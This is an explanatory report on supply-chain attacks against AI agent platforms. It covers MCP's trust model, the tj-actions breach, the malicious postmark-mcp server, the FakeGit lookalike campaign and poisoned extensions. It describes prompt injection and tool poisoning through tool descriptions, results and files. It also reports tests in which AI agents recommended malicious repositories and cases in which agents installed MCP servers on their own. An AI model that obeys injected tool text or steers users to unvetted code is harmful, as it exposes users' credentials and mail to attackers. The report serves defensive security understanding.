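# Supply-Chain Compromise Through Third-Party Tools and MCP Servers in Agent Platforms

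## What is an agent trusting when it uses a tool someone else wrote?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. Agents run on an agent platform, the software that holds their credentials and connects them to tools. In larger installations, an orchestrator, which is itself an agent, plans a task, chooses tools and delegates work to other agents with little or no approval of individual steps. An organisation can write its own tools, install them from public collections or connect to services that other companies host. Whoever maintains a tool can usually change it later.

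That convenience allows supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker reaches victims through software or a service they already trust. Suppose a bookkeeping firm lets an agent send invoices through a mail tool that an outside developer maintains. An attacker who wants the invoices could take over the developer's publishing account instead of breaking into the firm. If the attacker then releases an altered version of the tool, the firm's own computers will fetch it and run it.

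### The protocol between agents and tools

Many such tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 so that developers would not have to build a separate connection between each application and each tool. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application through this protocol. It may run on a remote machine or be a small script on the user's laptop.

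The current revision of the specification is 2026-07-28. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning*, the date marks the last change that broke compatibility, so the maintainers can add compatible changes without changing it. They plan the next revision for 30 March 2027, according to a roadmap updated on 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

In December 2025, Anthropic gave the MCP standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the maintainers keep control of the technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). MCP's governance page lists two Lead Maintainers with the final say, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six other Core Maintainers who help them steer the specification. Individuals hold these seats, and none is reserved for a company. The maintainers' authority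 covers the specification, the official development kits, the documentation and a few reference servers, but not the servers that other people write.

Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, reported 10,000 active MCP servers on 9 December 2025. This is the project's own figure and is now about a year old. The official MCP Registry, an index the project opened in September 2025, held close to two thousand entries that November, according to Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025). If the two counts are comparable, the index covered about a fifth of active servers. Use of the protocol has grown since. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits in July 2026, up from the 97 million Soria Parra reported in December. Downloads don't show how many servers exist, though, since one automated build may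 fetch the same kit many times a day.

### One request, step by step

A user at the bookkeeping firm types "email this invoice to the client". In MCP, the application that receives this request is called the host. The host can use two servers, one that reads files and one that sends mail. It keeps a separate connector, called a client, for each server, and each client connects only to its own server.

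The host starts a local server as a process on the same machine and connects to a remote one over the web. In older revisions of the protocol, the two sides then performed a handshake. The July 2026 revision removed it, and every request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities.

The client then requests each server's list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that, for each tool, the mail server returns a name such as `send_email`, a description in ordinary language, and a schema for the parameters (recipient, subject, body, attachment). The server may also include a display title. This report uses "tool description" to mean the ordinary-language description and the schema together.

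The application then decides what to do with the list, because the protocol does not regulate how applications use their models. Model Context Protocol, in its introductory walk-through, has the host merge the tools of all connected servers into one registry and pass it to the model. The descriptions thereby enter the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output, alongside the user's sentence and the description of the file tool. The specification defines a description as human-readable text, but a user may see only the title, while the model receives the full description.

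The model now emits a call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. For this request, it would probably call the file tool to fetch the invoice, then `send_email`. The model has no connection to the mail server; the host intercepts each call and passes it to the right server.

A person could step in at this point. The specification says that somebody SHOULD always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation, not a requirement (MUST), so an application that sends the mail without asking anyone still conforms. An overview page that Model Context Protocol published before the July revision is firmer, saying that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But that "must" is in lower case, and the maintainers say on the same page that only capitalized words are binding. They also concede there that the protocol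 cannot enforce its security principles.

Once the call goes through, the mail server runs its code and contacts the mail provider. To do so it needs a credential, usually an access token, which is a string that lets whoever holds it act with the rights of an account. The mail server attaches the token to its request, and the provider recognises it as the firm's and sends the invoice. An ordinary token works from any computer, so a thief who copies it can send mail as the firm without knowing the password.

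Finally, the server returns a result, such as "Message sent to the client". The host adds it to the context, and the model either makes another call or tells the user that the job is done. The model receives only the server's report, not the contents of the outbox, and a server that had also sent a copy to a stranger could return the same sentence. The server may instead return a request for more input, such as a missing user name. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached, so a server can request information from the user in the middle of a task.

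### Where the token comes from

The mail server usually gets its token through an OAuth grant, a user's permission for an application to act on their account. The user's browser opens a page where the mail provider asks for permission to let the application read and send mail. If the user clicks "allow", the provider issues tokens to the application. The password stays with the provider, and the user can withdraw the permission later.

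A remote MCP server normally involves two tokens, one that lets the client use the server and one that lets the server use the mailbox. Someone who steals the client's token can call the server's tools, but someone who steals the mailbox token can access the mail provider directly, without going through the model or the MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to accept any token that was not issued for them, partly because an attacker who breaks into one service could otherwise use the tokens found there at others.

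In practice, existing MCP servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens", according to the maintainers' November roadmap. An API key is a fixed secret that a user copies into a settings file, and a refresh token lets a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Both can keep working long after the user has forgotten about them. The maintainers also note that MCP's authorization rules assume a person with a browser is there to give consent, whereas the caller is increasingly an agent acting for somebody who isn't there.

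What an attacker can do with a stolen token depends on its scope, the set of actions it permits. The same security guidance describes a server that offers every scope it has and a client that requests them all at the start, so a single token covers files, databases and administration. Such a token makes lateral movement easy, which means using access to one system to gain access to another. Lateral movement is also possible with a narrow token. An attacker who can read the firm's mail can request a password reset from the firm's accounting service, open the link that arrives by email, and log in there, even though the mail tool was never connected to the accounting service.

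### Local and remote servers

A local server is a process on the user's own machine, typically serving one application. The file server in the invoice example would normally be local, since it has to be where the files are. Unless someone confines it, a local server runs with the same rights as the application that started it. After a laboratory test, Kaspersky's researchers wrote in Securelist that installing an MCP server means letting it run code with the user's privileges. It can read any file the user can read and open its own connections to the internet. A mail server installed locally could therefore read the firm's payroll, even though none of its tools is for handling files, because the tool list shows only what the model can ask the program to do, while the program itself can do anything the process's rights allow.

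A remote server runs on its operator's machines and usually serves many clients at once. Sentry, which sells software error monitoring, runs one for its own service. A remote server cannot browse the user's disk, but it receives the arguments of each call, including the invoice if it is attached, and may hold tokens for the accounts on which it acts. A break-in at the operator can expose many customers. Customers also cannot inspect the server's code, and the operator can replace that code between calls without anything changing on the customer's side.

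A firm that moves from a local MCP server for email to a remote one protects the payroll files on its machine but gives its mailbox token to another company. Which option is safer depends on what else is on the firm's machine and how well the remote server's operator secures its own machines.

### How a local server gets onto the machine

Most programmers get a server's code from a package registry, a public store of software that other programs can download by name, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Securelist also mentions Docker Hub, which distributes programs bundled with the environment they run in, and the release pages of the code-hosting site GitHub. Installing a package generally also installs its dependencies, which are other people's packages that it needs to run, and their dependencies in turn.

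A launcher such as `npx` can download a package from npm and run it in a single step. An AI application's settings file may therefore contain only a line specifying which package the launcher should fetch and start, rather than the server itself. If that line doesn't specify a version, a later start may run a newer release without anyone at the firm editing anything, depending on what the launcher has cached.

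The maintainers do use the word MUST for applications that offer to set up a local server with one click. These applications must show the user the complete start command and get explicit approval before running it. But the user is approving a command that names a package, and the screen doesn't show what that package will contain next month. People disagree about who is responsible for making such local commands safe.

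### What the firm relies on

Here, the firm trusts a part of the arrangement if it relies on that part and nothing in the normal handling of a request would stop that part from misbehaving. The walk-through has six such parts.

| Part | Where the invoice request depends on it | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The server's code | It runs at start-up and at every call | It sends the invoice and also copies other files |
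| Its dependencies | They run inside the server, with the same rights | One library among dozens reads the mail token |
| Its operator | For a remote server, the operator runs the code and may store the tokens | Someone inside the operator's systems uses the tokens directly |
| Its descriptions | The model works from them when it picks a tool and fills in the recipient | The text steers the model to a different tool or address |
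| Its results | The model continues from whatever comes back | The report is false, or contains instructions |
| The update channel | A registry, a launcher or the operator delivers the next version | Harmful code takes the place of harmless code |

Checking one part gives little assurance about the others. A dependency can steal a firm's token even if the firm has read every line of the server's code, and an honest developer can lose control of the account used to publish updates.

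Any software carries risks from its code, dependencies, operators and updates. Tool descriptions and results pose a new kind of risk because a language model reads them and acts on them. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, likewise separates older threats that MCP amplifies from attacks that are new. The underlying weakness is prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. For example, the invoice PDF could contain a line telling the reader to send all other invoices to a certain address. A human clerk would find that odd, but a model may comply. Researchers call this tool poisoning when the text is in a tool's description.

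Under the principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host enforces this separation. A mail server, for example, cannot open a file server's data through the protocol. But the mail server's description and results enter the same context as everything else, and the model working from that context can call the file tool. The separation therefore restricts data moving directly between servers but does much less to restrict text that passes through the model.

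The host also cannot rely on a server's description of its own tools alone. A tool may carry annotations, such as one marking it as read-only. Model Context Protocol (2026) stressed in a March post that these are hints and are not guaranteed to be true. A tool without annotations counts by default as one that may alter or destroy data, but a malicious mail server can still label `send_email` as read-only. Clients have to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so whoever chose the server still has to decide whether to trust it.

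That choice can also go out of date. A server's tool list may change, and the specification lets the server notify the client, which fetches the new list. The host can then give that list to the model in the middle of a conversation. The published message sequence has no step for the user to review the new descriptions. The list may also vary with the caller's authorization, so a reviewer using a test account may not see all the tools available to the firm's agent. If someone replaces a tool's code but leaves its description unchanged, the list stays the same and the server has no change to announce. Attackers have already exploited automatic trust in updates outside agent platforms, in the March 2025 breach of the GitHub component tj-actions.

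## How did the tj-actions breach of March 2025 spread?

GitHub hosts source code in repositories, and many users also have it run their CI/CD, the automated building, testing and release of software. The user writes a workflow, a file listing the steps that a machine called a runner carries out when something happens in the repository, such as a colleague proposing a change. Many steps call an action, a ready-made component that often comes from an outside developer. One action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a change affects so that a workflow can, for example, test only those. In March 2025, when more than 23,000 repositories were using it, an attacker altered it to print its users' secrets.

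Workflows often need credentials, for example to publish a package or update a website, and the repository's owner stores these with GitHub as secrets. GitHub also issues a temporary token for each run so that the workflow can work on the repository itself. An action runs on the same runner as the rest of the workflow, so malicious code in it can search the runner's memory for all of these credentials, even if the action is only meant to list files.

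### Tags and commit hashes

A workflow names an action and a version, as in `tj-actions/changed-files@v39`. Here `v39` is a tag, a label that the maintainers attach to one commit, which is a saved state of the code. They can later move the tag to another commit, usually for a good reason. The runner looks up the tag each time the workflow runs, so when a project moves its `v4` tag to a release that fixes a bug, everyone who asked for `v4` gets the fix without editing anything. A malicious change can spread the same way. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in its security roadmap for Actions that such a change can immediately reach every workflow that refers to the tag.

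The alternative is to name the commit by its hash, a 40-character string calculated from the content. Changing the content changes the hash, so in practice nobody can make an old hash point to new code. Naming one exact version, so that updates do not arrive automatically, is called pinning.

Researchers had described the danger of movable tags well before 2025. *CVE-2023-49291 and More* (Khan, 2024), published fourteen months before the breach, describes a talk at the hacker conference Defcon in which Asi Greenholts and his team at Palo Alto Networks outlined how an attacker could take over one action and move its tags to reach other projects. Khan looked for vulnerable actions and found a bug in the tests of changed-files itself.

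### From SpotBugs to reviewdog

Greenholts later helped to reconstruct the breach. In *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, Gil, Hahami and colleagues investigated it for Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, using surviving commits, logs and conversations with the maintainers. Their first account, published on 20 March 2025, traced the breach back only to reviewdog, a group that publishes code-review tools. An update on 2 April added the earlier steps.

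The chain of events began on 28 November 2024, when a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in Java programs, had trouble with the automated build of a side project, sonar-findbugs. To work around the problem, the maintainer changed the workflow to use their own personal access token, which also had permissions on the main SpotBugs repository.

Eight days later, on 6 December, the attacker sent sonar-findbugs a pull request, a proposal to merge changes. Outsiders can do this with most public projects by editing their own copy, called a fork. The pull request changed a build script, and the workflow ran the changed script before anyone had accepted the proposal, which gave the attacker the maintainer's token.

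The workflow's trigger, `pull_request_target`, made this possible. Under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, GitHub withholds secrets when a pull request comes from a fork. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that `pull_request_target` supplies those secrets but by default runs only the repository's own code. It becomes dangerous when a developer writes the workflow to fetch and run the outsider's code, often to test pull requests with the secrets available. GitHub calls the resulting attack a "pwn request" and had warned developers about the trigger for years.

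The attacker is not known to have used the stolen token for the next 95 days. Then, at 10:50 UTC on 11 March 2025, the attacker used it to invite a throwaway account into the main SpotBugs repository. Two minutes later that account uploaded a branch, a parallel version of the code, containing a new workflow. The account deleted the branch within a second, but GitHub had already started the workflow, which collected all of the repository's secrets and encrypted them so that only the attacker could read them. One of these secrets was the personal token of a second developer, who helped maintain both SpotBugs and reviewdog. This step worked because anyone with write access could add a workflow, and the new workflow could read the repository's secrets.

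The second developer's token gave write access to reviewdog/action-setup, a small action that other actions call to prepare a runner. The attacker had put malicious code in a fork of it. GitHub makes a fork's commits reachable through the original repository, so the code appeared to be part of action-setup although no reviewdog maintainer had merged it. Write access includes the right to move tags, and at 18:42 UTC the attacker moved the `v1` tag to this code. Someone moved it back to clean code at 20:31, presumably the attacker, since nobody else had noticed anything yet. GitHub's audit log does not record tag moves for organisations on its free plan.

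### From reviewdog to Coinbase

The `v1` tag of action-setup pointed to the malicious code for a little under two hours. During that time, the tj-actions project ran its automated checks on changed-files. The checks called another tj-actions component, eslint-changed-files, which called action-setup by that tag. This gave the attacker the tj-bot-actions account's personal token, which had write access to changed-files. A nested action runs with the same access as the action that calls it, but the workflow file listed only the outer action.

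The attacker could now have attacked every user of changed-files but targeted only one at first. On 12 March a throwaway account copied three repositories of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and began practising on one of them, agentkit. Agentkit had started calling changed-files by its `v39` tag only on 7 March. The attacker moved that tag to code written specifically for agentkit, and agentkit's workflow ran the code at 15:10 UTC on 14 March. The workflow had every write permission available, so the attacker gained a token with write access to agentkit.

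A Coinbase maintainer deleted the workflow at 16:37 after a warning from an outside researcher. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack had not damaged agentkit or any other Coinbase asset. Gil's team also concluded that the attacker had not been able to use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages.

Twenty minutes after the deletion, the attacker moved the remaining tags. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, put the time at 16:57:45 UTC and counted 361 tagged versions, all pointing to the same malicious commit. The attacker had disguised this commit as the work of Renovate, a bot that proposes routine updates, and added it to one of the real bot's pull requests, which the repository merged automatically. Any workflow that called changed-files by a tag now printed the secrets in its runner's memory to its log, which anyone could read if the repository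 was public.

Gil and colleagues could not explain why someone who had worked quietly for months would end with such a conspicuous attack. Logs are also a poor way to collect secrets. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, points out that many of the tokens would have expired before the attacker could gather them, and suspects that the attacker was after one particular repository. The attacker may have given up on stealth after losing access to Coinbase, which would fit the timing, but nobody has shown this. The three-month pause is also unexplained, though Unit 42 hypothesizes that the attacker was watching the projects that used changed-files and waiting for a valuable one.

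Reports from March 2025 often give reviewdog as the root cause. Some, including SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed*, also suggest that the attacker got in through reviewdog's practice of automatically inviting contributors and giving them write access. Unit 42's April findings supersede both points.

### How long was the malicious version available, and to whom?

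In *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to check every use of changed-files between 00:00 UTC on 12 March and 12:00 on 15 March, a period of three and a half days. The security vendor OX Security instead describes a "few hours" of exposure.

CISA's date range is meant for audits and includes the days when the attacker already had write access and was preparing the version for Coinbase. For everyone else, the exposure began at 16:57 on 14 March. GitHub removed the action at about 14:00 UTC on 15 March, roughly 21 hours later, according to BeyondMachines, a site that compiles security news. That end time is less certain than the start. BeyondMachines also puts the first detection at 16:00 on 14 March, almost an hour before the mass change of tags, so its times may be approximate. Still, "a few hours" looks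 too short. An organisation auditing its old logs should use CISA's range and add a couple of hours at the end.

Workflows that pinned the action to the commit hash of an older version kept running clean code. Pinning to a tag gave no protection, even when the tag named a precise release such as `v45.0.7`, because the attacker had moved the tags. Two sources seem to disagree about this, but their statements are compatible. Stiliadis (2025), in *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack*, wrote for the security company Endor Labs that all versions were affected, meaning all tags. OX Security wrote that users who had pinned the action were unaffected, meaning those who had pinned it to a commit hash.

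There are two exceptions. A user who updated to the malicious commit's hash during the exposure would have pinned the malicious code. A hash also fixes only the action it names, not necessarily the other actions that action calls. Even if the maintainers of changed-files had pinned eslint-changed-files to a hash, that action would still have called reviewdog by the movable `v1` tag, and the attacker would still have got the maintainers' token.

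### Exposure and harm

The malicious code could have run in 23,000 repositories. A repository could lose a secret only if one of its workflows ran during those 21 hours, called the action by a tag and had secrets in memory. Someone then had to find the secret while it still worked for the loss to do harm.

Two security companies, Endor Labs and GitGuardian, separately tried to count the actual leaks. This report takes Endor Labs' results from Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*. GitGuardian started its search from workflow files changed in the previous six months. The two companies are the only sources for the numbers.

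| | Endor Labs | GitGuardian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referred to the action | 5,416 repositories | about 14,000 repositories |
| Ran during the attack | 614 repositories | 1,104 workflow runs |
| Leaked secrets or showed signs of the attack | 218 repositories | 276 workflow runs |

The bottom row compares repositories with runs, so 218 and 276 are close partly by coincidence. Both companies found that only a small share of the exposed projects had leaked anything, about 4% of the repositories Endor Labs examined. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the owners of 237 repositories had followed the standard advice and deleted the relevant logs before GitGuardian looked.

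Of the 603 leaked secrets that GitGuardian found, 77% were temporary tokens that GitHub issues for each run, which expire when the job ends or within 24 hours. GitGuardian tested the secrets and could confirm only 1% as still valid. Some longer-lived credentials did leak, including keys for Docker Hub and Amazon's cloud. SecurityWeek reported at the time that there was no evidence of anyone taking the data, and Stiliadis knew of no open-source package that attackers had altered as a result. Someone could still have taken secrets unnoticed, since copying a token from a public log leaves few traces.

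The few tokens the attacker used to move between projects were more dangerous than the hundreds exposed in the logs. The SpotBugs maintainer's token still worked 95 days after it was stolen, and the second developer's token gave access to repositories in two unrelated projects. If these tokens had expired within a day, the attacker would have had to move from sonar-findbugs to SpotBugs in December.

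Unit 42 also estimated how far the attack could have spread. Gil and colleagues searched for projects that depended on reviewdog/action-setup, then for projects that depended on those, and so on. They found 3,047 direct dependents, then 4,941, 70,538 and 159,986 repositories at the next three levels. These figures undercount public dependents because the search tool returned partial results and some projects had already removed the action.

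These figures greatly overstate the harm. The tree includes repositories even if none of their workflows ran while the `v1` tag pointed to malicious code. It also includes actions that used reviewdog only in their own automated checks, as changed-files did. To reach the users of such an action, the attacker first has to steal a token with write access from those checks and then alter the action, as Unit 42 documented for changed-files. Reaching all 160,000 repositories would have required doing this many times.

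### What GitHub has changed

A GitHub spokesperson told SecurityWeek that there was no evidence that GitHub's own systems were compromised. This is consistent with Unit 42's account, in which the attacker mostly used features that worked as designed. GitHub has since changed several of those features, though some of the changes are optional or recent.

GitHub is making `pull_request_target`, the trigger that exposed the first token, harder to misuse. Since June 2026, `actions/checkout`, the standard action for fetching code into a workflow, has refused to fetch an outsider's proposal under this trigger unless the workflow's author explicitly allows it. GitHub (2026) notes that this doesn't cover workflows that fetch the code by other means. On 2 December 2026, GitHub will block the trigger in public repositories that have no policy allowing it, according to *pull_request_target blocked by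 default December 2* (2026). It had originally planned this for 2 November. Private repositories will keep the old behaviour.

At SpotBugs, the attacker added a workflow that could read all the secrets. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held workflow runs it considers suspicious in public repositories until a collaborator with write access approves them. But the attacker's throwaway account had write access, so a hold would have helped only if GitHub stopped that account from approving its own run. Scoped secrets would address the problem more directly. GitHub's March 2026 roadmap described them as credentials that a modified or unexpected workflow would not receive, but GitHub's list of the protections it shipped or previewed between March and July does not include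 them.

There are now several remedies for movable tags. GitHub (2025) gave administrators a setting that makes any workflow fail if it calls an action without a full commit hash. It also introduced immutable releases, whose tags nobody can move or delete. Lock files, which record the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, followed in October 2026. Citing the news site InfoQ, Owen (2026) writes in *What GitHub Actions lockfiles mean for your CI* that they became generally available on 28 October and also cover nested actions. Covering nested actions would close the gap that exposed the changed-files token. Lock files wouldn't help someone who locks a version that is already malicious, and GitHub (2026) tells users to review a dependency before locking it.

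Users have to adopt these measures, and most had not adopted the older one, pinning actions to a hash. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) reported that 71% of organisations never pinned any. The figure comes from a vendor and predates lock files. In March 2026 attackers again moved version tags to malicious code, in an action for the security scanner Trivy. The same campaign also hit the AI software library LiteLLM.

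Pinning to a hash also blocks automatic security fixes, because they arrive through the same movable tags that can deliver malicious code. When GitHub added the new checkout protection to older versions in July 2026, workflows that used a major-version tag such as `v4` received it automatically, but maintainers had to upgrade those pinned to a hash.

### How far does the comparison with agents hold?

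The developers of agentkit chose to use changed-files, but not reviewdog or SpotBugs. Reviewdog never ran in their workflow, and SpotBugs was connected to reviewdog only through one developer's token, so a complete list of their software's components would have included neither. The bookkeeping firm that installs a mail server for its agent is in the same position. It depends on how well the server's developer protects their tokens, and on the security of other projects where the developer has left one.

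Agent platforms have a close counterpart to movable references. A settings file that names a package but no version works much as `v39` did for agentkit. Pinning is harder to apply to a remote MCP server than on GitHub because the customer never downloads the server's code.

Changed-files needed only a list of files, but it ran where it could read the workflow's credentials. A local MCP server can likewise read whatever the user's account can read. The user's laptop may well hold more secrets than a runner, which normally receives only what one workflow needs.

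Agents differ from workflows in how the next step is chosen. A workflow's author writes the steps in advance, and the runner carries them out in order. The attacker could change the code behind a step, but could not have made agentkit's workflow call a different action by placing a sentence in a file. Prompt injection can do this to an agent. Even the disguised Renovate commit did not work this way, because the repository merged it under a fixed rule. The breach therefore shows how an attack spreads through stolen credentials, but provides no evidence of how often a model would follow malicious text.

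A person also seems to have directed the attack throughout, choosing each target and sometimes waiting for months. Attackers have since automated some of this work. Datadog Security Labs describe a campaign called hackerbot-claw that used AI to attack GitHub workflows. StepSecurity, the company that first detected the tj-actions breach, found that the campaign ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. However, the attacker in that campaign used AI as a tool, and the victims were ordinary workflows.

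In the tj-actions breach, the attacker went after the pipeline used to build agentkit, a toolkit that lets AI agents carry out transactions on a blockchain. The breach was not an attack on agents themselves, and no agent took part in it. Gil and colleagues think the attacker probably wanted to use agentkit to reach further victims. If the attacker had released an altered version of the toolkit, developers could have installed the malicious code themselves and run it inside their own agents.

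## How does malicious tool code get into an agent platform?

An attacker can publish a malicious tool and wait for someone to install it. This works only if someone chooses the malicious tool, so attackers put much of their effort into plausible names, search rankings and directory listings. An attacker can also alter a tool that people already use, as in the tj-actions breach. This requires a stolen publishing account or access to the service that distributes the tool, but the malicious code can then reach users through a normal update.

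### The false Postmark server

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 it had an MCP server on GitHub but, it later said, had never published one on npm, so anyone could take the name `postmark-mcp` there. A developer published a copy of Postmark's code under that name on 15 September. According to the security news site The Hacker News, version 1.0.16 followed two days later and differed from the original by one line, which blind-copied every email the server sent to the developer's address.

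At the bookkeeping firm, a user who approved every call would have seen only the right recipient, because the server added the blind copy after it received the call. The client who got the invoice couldn't have noticed either, since recipients can't see who was blind-copied.

Koi, the security company that discovered the line, called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Other sources confirm that the line exists. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a database entry based on a report from Google's open-source security team, gives the same starting version, and Spectra Assure Community's *postmark-mcp* lists reports from the security companies Snyk and ReversingLabs.

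Koi described the developer both as a reputable engineer who betrayed his users after releasing fifteen clean versions and as an impersonator. Postmark described the developer only as an impersonator. The release dates fit Postmark's account better. Fifteen clean versions in two days may make a package look well maintained, but two days is too short for users to come to rely on it.

Koi reported 1,500 downloads of the package every week, while The Hacker News gave a total of 1,643. Both figures can be right. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. That was ten days after the upload, so most of the downloads could have fallen within one week, but the package had not existed long enough to have a steady weekly rate.

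Koi estimated the number of victims from the 1,500 weekly downloads. It assumed that 20% were in active use and counted each of those as one organisation, which gives 300. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi presented this as a guess and offered no measurements to support its assumptions. As with MCP's development kits, downloads are a poor count of users, and the 1,500 also includes downloads of the clean versions.

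Download counts have misled people in other cases too. Researchers reported 35,800 downloads of malicious extensions on Open VSX, a marketplace for code-editor extensions, but its operator said bots had inflated the count, according to The Hacker News' *Eclipse Foundation Revokes Leaked Open VSX Tokens Following Wiz Discovery* (2025). In the Postmark case, Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly applied Koi's 20% figure to 15,000 users, which would give 3,000 organisations instead of 300.

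The malicious version of the server was eight days old when Koi published its findings, although Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* reported that the server had forwarded emails for months. Installed copies kept working after the developer deleted the package from npm, so some users may have had emails forwarded for more than eight days. None of these reports names a victim.

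### Lookalikes on GitHub

Other attackers created about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub in a campaign called FakeGit. More than 800 of these posed as MCP servers or as skills, which are sets of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The security company Island investigated the campaign, which peaked in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026).

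The attackers copied real projects and real developers' profiles. One account name differed from a known developer's by a single character. Victims who downloaded a ZIP archive and followed the set-up instructions started a program called SmartLoader, which installed StealC. StealC steals passwords and active sessions, the data that keeps a user logged in to a website, so changing a password after an infection is not enough. An earlier attacker delivered StealC in the same way, using a copy of an MCP server for Oura, a health tool.

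FakeGit's files had been downloaded more than 14 million times by July 2026, but this count is weak evidence of how much malicious code reached agent platforms. It comes from about 200 repositories and covers the whole campaign, in which only about one in ten repositories posed as skills or MCP servers. A download also doesn't show that anyone ran the file.

The evidence is weaker for another campaign, reported in April 2026, in which attackers supposedly spent four months stealing credentials through lookalike MCP servers and malicious forks. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* is an AI-generated summary that names no researchers. The OECD's monitor also classed the case as a hazard, on the grounds that the underlying article described no actual incident. The description would fit FakeGit, but it is too vague to show that the two are the same.

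Island also tested whether AI agents would find the fake repositories without being given a link. When asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini and ChatGPT recommended the same malicious repository as their first choice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recommended a legitimate skill in one run but also gave the installation steps for a malicious repository. In other runs it inspected that repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

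In the tests Island described, the agents gave instructions to a user, who still had to run the file, although The Hacker News' *FakeGit Campaign Uses 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread SmartLoader Malware* (2026) described this as an agent acting for the attacker without human involvement. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reported that agents do sometimes install MCP servers themselves, including outdated ones that nobody maintains.

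In another operation, two MCP servers on GitHub were presented as tools for checking a user's reward points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The user had to copy the code and add the server to an agent's settings. The malware then ran whenever the agent started the server. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) dates the original report, by the security company Apiiro, to 26 November.

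In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server fetched its malicious payload about 18 seconds after starting, before the agent had called any tool. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) notes that an approval prompt for a later tool call would not have stopped the download. Tools that scan registry packages would also have missed the attack, because the code ran directly from the copied repository.

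Developers often judge a project by its popularity and recent activity, and the attackers had faked both. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, and 1,222 of them appeared to have been created in batches. A bot had written nearly all of the 26,511 commits. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make.

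The malware included a program that monitored the clipboard and replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' own. Their 23 addresses had received about $49,900 since February. This is the best evidence of profit in any of the lookalike cases, though it measures money received rather than victims' losses. Apiiro also found 36 live repositories in the operation, so some of the money may have come from people who never used the two MCP servers.

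### Worms in package registries

A worm is malware that spreads without a person directing each step. On a package registry, it typically searches an infected developer's machine for publishing tokens and uses them to release infected versions of that developer's packages, which then infect the people who install them. The tj-actions attacker moved between projects in a similar way, but by hand.

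Researchers named a 2025 malware campaign on the Open VSX marketplace "GlassWorm". The Eclipse Foundation, which runs the marketplace, objected that the malware was not a self-replicating worm because it had to steal developers' credentials before it could spread. Registries can use this dependence on credentials to slow such malware. The foundation responded to the campaign by shortening the lifetime of publishing tokens, so that a stolen one would stop working sooner.

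In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted keys for AI coding assistants. The evidence for this is thin, because Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* mentions it in only one sentence and doesn't name the packages or count victims. The article is mainly about dependencies that change while a server's own version stays the same. A worm could use such a change to enter a server even if its developer made no mistake.

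Another attack that month is better documented but did not involve an MCP server. On 5 June, a worm called Miasma reached Microsoft's GitHub repositories through a contributor's account that attackers had compromised earlier. Kurmi, in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, reported that the attackers added configuration files to one repository. The files would run a credential-stealing program when a developer opened the repository in a coding agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, or in the editors Cursor and VS Code, even if the developer had not installed a tool from it.

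GitHub disabled 73 repositories in response, by Kurmi's count. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* also reported more than 70 and cited a statement from Microsoft, GitHub's owner. Disabling a repository is a precaution, so this is not a count of infected projects. The attack may have been unrelated to the worm on PyPI.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

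Users of Cursor, a code editor based on the open-source part of Microsoft's VS Code, can connect it to Claude Code with an extension from an extension marketplace. The extension is part of the agent's own software, not an MCP server, but it runs on the user's machine as a local MCP server does, and automatic updates can replace it.

According to CNA, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered version of the extension for roughly 11 hours on 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor said it affected at most 5,000 users. Some outlets reported this upper limit as the actual number. For instance, Business Today's *Cursor flags malicious Claude Code extension, up to 5,000 users affected* states that the incident had already affected 5,000 users, although it also quotes Cursor's "at most".

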